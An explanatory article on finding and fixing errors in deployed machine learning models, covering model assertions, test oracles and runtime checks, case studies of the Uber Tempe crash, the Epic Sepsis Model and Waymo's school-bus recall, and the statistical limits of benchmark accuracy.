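# Finding and fixing errors in deployed machine learning models for high-stakes uses

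## What does it mean to debug a model that is already in use?

Debugging a deployed machine learning model means finding the errors it makes on live data, tracing their causes and fixing them. A deployed model is a trained model whose outputs people or other software act on, such as a detector that counts cars at an intersection or a classifier that reads heart recordings. The work differs from ordinary software debugging because a model's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The volume of data also makes debugging difficult. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that Tesla's cars would take in over 100 times more images in a day than the largest image dataset of the time contained, so a team could label only a tiny fraction of them.

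### A car detector as an example

Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes how researchers at Stanford University ran an object detector named SSD on footage from a security camera at a traffic intersection. SSD takes one frame of video and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score, a number that expresses how strongly the model favours that output. The score is also an output of the model and can be misleading. A wrong output with a high score is called a high-confidence error.

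*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a parameterized function learned from data. The parameters are numbers inside the function, and a detector like SSD has millions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs agree with a set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer someone recorded as correct. For the detector, a label is a box a person drew around a car, and people sometimes draw the box badly or overlook the car. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a fixed test set.

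A survey of the field, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), separates this figure from the quantity that matters in use. Write h(x) for the model's output on an input x, c(x) for the true answer, and D for the distribution of the data still to come. The correctness of the model is then

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this in advance, because the future inputs do not exist yet. Developers estimate it from m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ:

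Ê(h) = (1/m) × (the number of test inputs for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the test inputs and D, and between the labels and the truth. (A detector returns many boxes per frame, so its developers replace the plain equality with a rule about how closely a box must overlap a labelled one. The reasoning stays the same.)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. SSD had this problem from its first day at the intersection, because it was trained on still photographs from MS-COCO and the camera there delivers video. In the footage, the box around a car flickers: it appears in one frame, disappears in the next and returns in the third, although the car never left. SSD processes each frame separately, so it doesn't use what it detected in one frame to find the car in the next.

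### Four steps

To debug an error like the flicker, someone has to detect it, find the condition that causes it, repair the model or the system around it, and check that the repair holds and breaks nothing else.

Detection begins before deployment, with tests on historical data, and must continue afterwards. *Machine Learning Testing* gives two reasons that apply to the camera: test data usually do not fully represent future data, and tests on stored data cannot reproduce problems in live use such as data loss and delayed calls. A person who watches the footage will spot the flicker in seconds, but nobody watches several days of an intersection, so the practical way to detect it is a short piece of code that compares neighbouring frames.

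To find the condition, engineers look for what the bad frames have in common. Perhaps most were taken at night, or most have errors in the lane farthest from the camera. A subset of the data that shares such a property is called a slice, and a slice with many errors points towards a cause. The cause may also lie outside the model. Naveed and colleagues explain that the model is one part of a larger machine learning system, which also includes data pipelines, serving software, an application that uses the outputs, and the people who run it all. A fault in one part can show up in another. A camera link that corrupts every tenth frame would produce much the same flicker as a weak detector, but retraining the detector would not fix it.

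Repair can therefore take several forms. Developers can send the bad frames to people for new labels and retrain the model on them. Stanford DAWN proposes two repairs that leave the model unchanged. A rule can fill in the missing box from its positions in the frames before and after, or the system can return control to a human operator when the error appears. The rule has to wait for the following frame, so it suits recorded video better than a car that must brake immediately. Naveed and colleagues add options used in production, including returning to an earlier version of the model and limiting what the system may do.

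The last step corresponds to regression testing in software engineering, which means running old tests again after a change. It matters more for a model than for a program because a patch to a program usually alters a few lines, whereas retraining can shift every parameter. A detector retrained to work better at night may get worse by day, and engineers will only find out by testing it on daytime cases it used to get right.

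Tools support some of the four steps better than others. In their review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed and colleagues found that software largely automates observing a running system and detecting problems, while people still do much of the work of investigating and responding to them.

### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

A programmer testing a sorting routine can fully specify the correct output as the same items in ascending order. A way to tell correct output from incorrect output is called a test oracle. The car detector has no such oracle for new footage, because a program that could already locate the cars in every frame would make the detector unnecessary.

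Researchers have tried to write the missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines a condition in formal logic for identifying a pedestrian, which requires an object with two distinct legs, a torso, two distinct arms and a head, with the limbs and torso connected. This condition wrongly includes shop-window mannequins and excludes people standing behind parked vans. A more basic problem is that the input is a grid of pixels, which contains no symbol for "leg". To apply the formula, a developer needs a leg detector, and must then define what counts as correct for that detector. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

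Some methods partly avoid this problem. In a simulator, the developer places the pedestrians and so knows where they are. *CAMUS* (2019) builds specifications on that knowledge, but this works only for simulated scenes. Developers can also use a pseudo-oracle, which means running two or more systems built for the same task on the same input and looking for disagreement. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this requires several runs per input and that separately built systems can share an error. For example, two detectors trained on the same still photographs might well miss the same car in the same frame.

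Even a known error may not trace back to a faulty line of code. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, observes that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce a model that deviates from the desired behaviour, because the data serve as the oracle and may misrepresent the problem. When SSD loses the car, its code is doing what its programmers intended. The error comes from the training images and the parameters learned from them. *Machine Learning Testing* accordingly tells developers to check the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework, since any of the three may contain a bug.

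The program also doesn't crash when the detector loses a car. An ordinary program that reads past the end of a list often stops with an error message that shows where the error occurred. The detector instead returns a shorter list of boxes, or an empty one, which would be valid output for an empty street. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures, in which the system stays available and its responses are technically valid, but their quality falls.

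Models also differ from ordinary software in which errors deserve debugging. One wrong result proves that a sorting routine has a bug, but as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) points out, it doesn't necessarily prove that a model has one, because developers accept a model on statistical measures such as accuracy, and a model with 95% accuracy is wrong one time in twenty. It is more useful to distinguish isolated errors from systematic ones, which recur under identifiable conditions. Kang and colleagues trace systematic errors to causes that include distribution shift (as between still images and video), gaps in the training data (such as a set with no snow-covered cars), and noisy inputs. A developer can write a check for an error that recurs and repair it, but can't do this for an isolated error, which may do just as much harm when it happens.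 Some errors look isolated only because no one has found the pattern yet. A missed car, for example, may seem to be an isolated error until someone notices that every missed car was white and the road was covered in snow.

### Program assertions

The practice that researchers adapted for this purpose, writing assertions, is older than most programming languages. In the mid-1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann developed the flow diagram, a drawing of a program as boxes and arrows, and published it in 1947. Priestley (2020), in *Flow Diagrams, Assertions, and Formal Methods*, traces how these diagrams came to include assertion boxes. An assertion box stated a relation that should hold whenever the program reached that point. It was there to help whoever checked the plan and did not instruct the computer to do anything.

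At a conference in Cambridge in June 1949, Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. Leroy (2021) reproduces the text in *How can we reason about software?*. Someone given only five four-digit numbers and their sum, 26104, must check the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also wrote down each column's total, the checker can verify the columns separately and in any order, for example by confirming that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. Turing proposed that the programmer similarly "should make assertions about the various states that the machine can reach". His example was a routine that computes a factorial by repeated addition, with a table of what each storage location should contain at each marked point. A person did the checking with pencil and paper.

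Computers began to evaluate assertions only later. The designers of Euclid, a 1977 programming language, gave assertions a fixed syntax. According to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a theorem prover was to remove every assertion it could prove, and the rest would be checked as the program ran. *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions* (Rosenblum, 1995) recommended assertions for detecting faults even in software already in production, and remarked that few programmers used them. Tony Hoare, who had devised rules for proving programs correct in 1969, found the practice well established when he joined Microsoft thirty years later. In *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009), he recalls his surprise that its developers used assertions to locate errors during overnight tests rather than to prove anything. They removed the assertions that took more computation before delivering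 the software.

In software, an assertion can be as simple as a line requiring that a list is not empty. If it fails, the program has a bug. Kang and colleagues adapted this idea to propose model assertions, which are functions over a model's inputs and outputs that signal when an error is likely, though not certain. For example, a check that fires when a car vanishes for one frame will usually have found a mistake by the detector, but sometimes a lorry has passed in front of the car.

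Such a check therefore needs a measure of its own quality, and the two standard ones are precision and recall. Suppose the detector processes 1,000 frames and makes an error in 40 of them. The check flags 25 frames, of which 20 contain a real error. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real errors, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. Recall takes much more work to measure, because someone has to examine not only the 25 flagged frames but also the other 975, or a fair sample of them, to find the errors the check missed.

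### Runtime checks beside other safeguards

A model assertion is a runtime check, which means it checks a system while the system is operating. Developers also have other safeguards, each of which gives assurance about something different.

Input validation compares incoming data with a schema, which describes the form the data should have. In a table of patient records, it can guarantee that every age is a number within a permitted range and that no required field is blank. It guarantees nothing about the model's output. It can also check little in video because, as *CAMUS* observes, every grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is technically an image, though few of them make sense.

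Testing before deployment shows how the model behaves on the inputs testers chose. Developers can use the results to estimate its accuracy on future data that resemble the test set, but the results do not guarantee correct behavior on any input outside that set.

Formal verification can prove that a system has a given property. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), it requires a model of the system, a model of the environment, and a mathematically stated property. The verifier then reports whether the property holds and, if it does not, usually gives a counterexample that shows how it fails. A proof covers every case that the two models describe, which no amount of testing achieves. But it depends on a specification, which perception lacks, and, as Hoare concedes, verification cannot protect against a mistake in the specification itself.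 Size was also an obstacle. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, the largest verified networks were orders of magnitude smaller than their own detectors. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the detector. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state precisely and mentions no learned component. On the road, however, the vehicle must still rely on its sensors to determine whether the property holds.

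A runtime check examines the frames that arrive after deployment, which the other safeguards never reached. It requires only a description of one thing that should not happen, rather than a complete specification, but it cannot guarantee that the model is correct. If the detector misses a car in every frame, for example, the flicker check reports nothing, because there is no detection to appear and disappear.

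## Why are undetected model errors a safety problem in high-stakes uses?

An undetected error becomes a safety problem when people or software act on the wrong output and nothing stops the action before it causes harm. If a detector that counts cars at an intersection misses one, the count is slightly low, but someone may die if a detector in a moving vehicle makes the same mistake.

An undetected model error is more likely to be a safety problem when the harm can't be undone, or when one model runs in thousands of places and repeats the error in all of them. The risk also rises when the correct answer arrives late or never, so nobody learns that the output was wrong, and when people come to rely on the output and stop checking for themselves. Each of these circumstances played a part in at least one of three cases: a fatal crash in Arizona, a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals,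 and a fleet of driverless taxis that drove past stopped school buses.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready in principle to take over. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

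The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. It classed each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the goal typical of its class. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, is usually to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

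The first classification below came from radar. The rest came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
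| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The woman was walking from left to right, towards the car's lane, but the software did not predict that she would enter it until 1.5 seconds before impact. Each time the software changed her class, it had only one position to work from, which gives no direction of travel. When the class stayed the same for a moment, as it did 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had a short history again, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle and predicted movement along the road instead of across it. Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian.

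Uber's staff knew that people cross roads in this way. The company trained its operators to expect it, and operators told the NTSB that they had seen it happen during tests. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the company had not corrected the gap in its software.

A consistency check, which fires when related outputs contradict each other, seems an obvious remedy. A rule that an object should not change class several times within a few seconds would have fired between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, provided the check kept its own record of the object's position. That would have been early enough to matter, because according to the NTSB, the car could have stopped in time if full braking had begun within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or by about 2.1 seconds before impact.

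A check can only signal a problem, and Uber had restricted how its software could respond to a late warning. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking very abruptly. It then held back the brakes for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software applied its maximum permitted braking only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

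In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and its one-second delay left only 0.2 seconds to respond. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

A consistency check might therefore have saved her if it had been connected to the brakes, but not if it had only written to a log. At 2.7 seconds before impact the car was roughly 50 metres from her, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at about 5 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. That rate is below the emergency threshold, so the one-second delay would not have applied.

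A check for unstable classifications could raise false alarms, because the system may well have kept changing its classification of harmless objects too. A car that brakes at every false alarm endangers the traffic behind it. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times in the year and a half before the crash, though ordinary inattention may explain those collisions. A single crash is not enough to estimate how often the check would have raised a false alarm.

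Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber simulated the crash with a revised version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and tested the revised software as a whole, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

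### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

A missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a car crash, because the patient was already ill and might have got worse anyway. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is an important example because treatment is urgent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

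In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

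Researchers outside Epic tested the first version of its sepsis model and obtained values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model ranked patients well in one study and slightly worse than chance in another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order adds little.

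In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems, with the first version running silently in the background for comparison. Sepsis developed in 7,401 of these, or 3.3%. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version's results were broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests at three sites.

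The model still produced many false alarms. When a condition is rare, a model can rank patients well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model's recall (sensitivity) was 60%. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the evaluation had sepsis, and 17% of those without it also scored above the threshold. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 41 would have sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16. It would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis, so its precision is 25 out of 188, or 13%. Precision at the other sites was between 20% and 26%.

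The workload is heavier for staff who want to know which patients need attention now. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff who responded to every score above the threshold would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one patient who would meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts and test the model locally before they rely on it. Local tests are needed because hospitals can need different thresholds. A score of 14 was enough to catch 60% of cases in Michigan, but the corresponding score at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. If a hospital like Michigan's copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients, and staff would see no sign of the mistake on the screen.

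Even a careful study cannot count every error, because the diagnoses used to check the model are incomplete. The researchers identified sepsis from signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had both a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient counts as free of sepsis and the model's low score counts as correct. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, that useful alert may count as a false alarm. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores that early. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases.

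The first version stayed in use after its weaknesses were discovered. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, almost three years after the second became available.

### One software release in 3,067 cars

In September 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The taxis often stopped correctly but set off again too soon.

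Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its software contained a feature to keep the taxis from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was obstructing the school bus, and moved the taxi out of the way. Waymo did not specify whether the fault lay in a learned model, in the rules that used its predictions, or in the combination of the two.

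All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the fault. A driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is only one driver, but a faulty software release gives every car in the fleet the same tendency. NHTSA used similar reasoning in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened an investigation that October. It had only one media report, about an incident in Atlanta, but judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

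Waymo's own monitoring had picked up what turned out to be the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the pattern in October, after such events became more frequent. They wrote a correction, and Waymo installed it in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Central control of the software had spread the error, but it also let Waymo update the whole fleet this quickly. The company told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

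The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December and had refused to suspend service while children were boarding and leaving buses (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January the district had recorded 23 violations, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction. The later incidents may have had other causes, which the inquiry is meant to establish. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles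 over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Austin could count the violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A district without cameras might have learned of a violation only if a driver or parent reported it. Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, so the recorded failures are probably a very small share of the total. They would barely affect an average over all of Waymo's driving, but they happened where children were likely to step into the road.

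### Can other safeguards absorb a model's errors?

Many engineers would object that every component fails sometimes, and that safety comes from the system around it. If a second system or an attentive person prevents the harm, the model's error matters much less. The NTSB took much the same position on the Tempe crash, expecting an experimental driving system to make mistakes and holding that the danger depended on Uber's safeguards.

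There is good evidence that a second system could have helped. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking system could detect pedestrians. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, also ran a physical test in which the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

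Uber had switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the commands, and both systems then ran together. A second system can compensate for a model's error only if it is active and doesn't fail for the same reason as the model.

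The human safeguard in Tempe was weaker than Uber had assumed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video from its in-car cameras.

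According to research, people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that seldom fail. This weakens the case for relying on human attention, because supervisors have less reason to stay alert as a model improves.

In hospitals, clinicians are better placed to catch a model's false alarms than its missed cases. A nurse can examine a flagged patient and dismiss the alert, though this takes some time. If no alert appears, the staff have to notice the illness themselves. To measure how far the model was ahead of clinicians, Wong and colleagues looked for the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). Among patients the model flagged correctly, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four sites. This suggests that clinicians recognise many cases without help, but may do so hours later.

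A human safeguard can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo's correction. An empty Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied.

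## What does a benchmark accuracy score leave out?

Benchmark accuracy estimates how often a model is right on data like the test set. Developers can calculate the estimate's margin of error and use the score to compare models on equal terms. The score does not show which inputs the model gets wrong, and a test set of ordinary size contains too few rare errors to measure how often they occur. Accuracy may also differ on other data, and the score is only as reliable as the test set's labels.

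If the m test inputs are independent draws from the distribution D and the model's true accuracy is a, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/m). For an image classifier that is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to 95.4%.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score, because both models are tested on the same images. Suppose a second classifier is right on 120 images that the first gets wrong, and wrong on 80 that the first gets right, so it leads by 40 images, or 0.4 points. Only the 200 images on which the models differ affect the lead, and its standard error is √200/10,000, or 0.14 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If developers had tested each model on its own 10,000 images, the standard error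 of the difference would have been about 0.31 points, and a lead of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

### Averages and slices

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the test set. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 images, or 0.5%, show snow-covered cars, and the classifier gets 20 of them right. Its accuracy on snow-covered cars is 40%, but the 30 errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, less than the margin of error.

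The proportions of different types of images may also change in use. If snow-covered cars make up 30% of the images in a northern city in January, the same classifier's accuracy there falls to about 79%.

In medicine, a model can make the most errors on the cases where errors do the most harm. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, described how a single class such as "lung cancer" contains visually and clinically different subsets that nobody has labelled, which they called hidden stratification. A model can do badly on one of these subsets with little effect on its overall score.

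Their clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing model trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed were X-rays without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

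A drain means that doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a hospital would most want the model to find the cases without a drain. But 80% of the cases in the test set had one, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients who had already been treated.

The researchers found a smaller gap in a hip-fracture model after a radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. Recall was 98.1% overall but 91.1% for fractures in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the 90.0% figure is based on about four missed cases.

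A model can do well on a rare slice and poorly on a common one. On a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images with surgical hardware, although few images showed any. It did worst, at 0.76, on degenerative joint disease, which was common. The changes are hard to see, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many mislabelled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that this weakness would matter much to patients.

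They found these slices because a radiologist listed the likely subtypes in advance or noticed a pattern in the mistakes. Both methods can miss a slice that nobody thinks of. Hospitals more often divide their data by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot expose failures caused by image properties that clinical records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that search for slices automatically.

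For software that processes language, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed testing one ability at a time. Their method, CheckList, asks testers to list the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and to write tests for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. A model that judges whether reviews are favourable should mark "The food was not good" as negative.
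- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "The service was awful" to a review should not make the output more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues had the team responsible for a commercial model of this kind try CheckList. Although the team had already tested its model extensively, it found new bugs that it could act on. In a second study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The models therefore had faults that accuracy on held-out data had not exposed. The bug counts don't measure how often real users would run into these faults, because testers write the examples instead of drawing them from live data.

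An average can also hide large differences between cities in a system's record on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's taxis with human driving in the same four cities. The taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results by city. The taxis crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, although the IIHS warned that this figure comes from a fairly small sample.

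Dividing the data reveals such problems but leaves fewer cases in each part. With only 50 images of snow-covered cars, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 40% runs from roughly 26% to 54%.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

A model that makes no errors on a test set may still make errors in use. The smaller the test set, the more often it could make them.

Suppose the model's true error rate is p and the n test cases are independent. The chance of seeing no error in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

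(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this size would have turned up at least one error more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

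A model with no errors on 10,000 test images may still have an error rate of up to 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a model with a 0.03% error rate would make about 32 errors an hour.

Testing on the video itself seems to give a much tighter bound. If a person checks all 108,000 frames and finds no error, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/108,000, or one error in 36,000 frames. This still allows an average of three errors an hour.

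But the rule assumes that the cases are independent, and neighbouring frames are not. They are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so a detector that finds a car in one frame will probably find it in the next. If 200 different cars pass during the hour, it may be more realistic to treat the hour as 200 cases, which gives a bound of 1.5%. The rule also does not apply to conditions missing from the test, so an hour without errors on a sunny afternoon provides no bound on the error rate at night.

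Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to autonomous vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal crash, then n miles without one establish that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. At the 2013 death rate, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles, which is also three divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

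This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate itself takes more miles, because the margin of error depends on the number of deaths. With x deaths, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

The third row below gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers. All figures use 95% confidence.

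| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving vehicles before they went on sale, at least as measured by deaths and injuries. Progress also becomes harder to measure as the vehicles improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

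When they wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the table. Those miles don't settle the matter, because they were not free of deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, was hit by another car and died. The taxi may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes people whom other drivers put in danger. If this death counts as a failure, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

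The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In August 2025 it released a version that made its taxis pass stopped school buses, so no number of miles driven before then could have revealed the fault.

The mileage does provide useful evidence about more common harms. Waymo calculates that its taxis had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures are the company's own, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

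### Equal scores and new data

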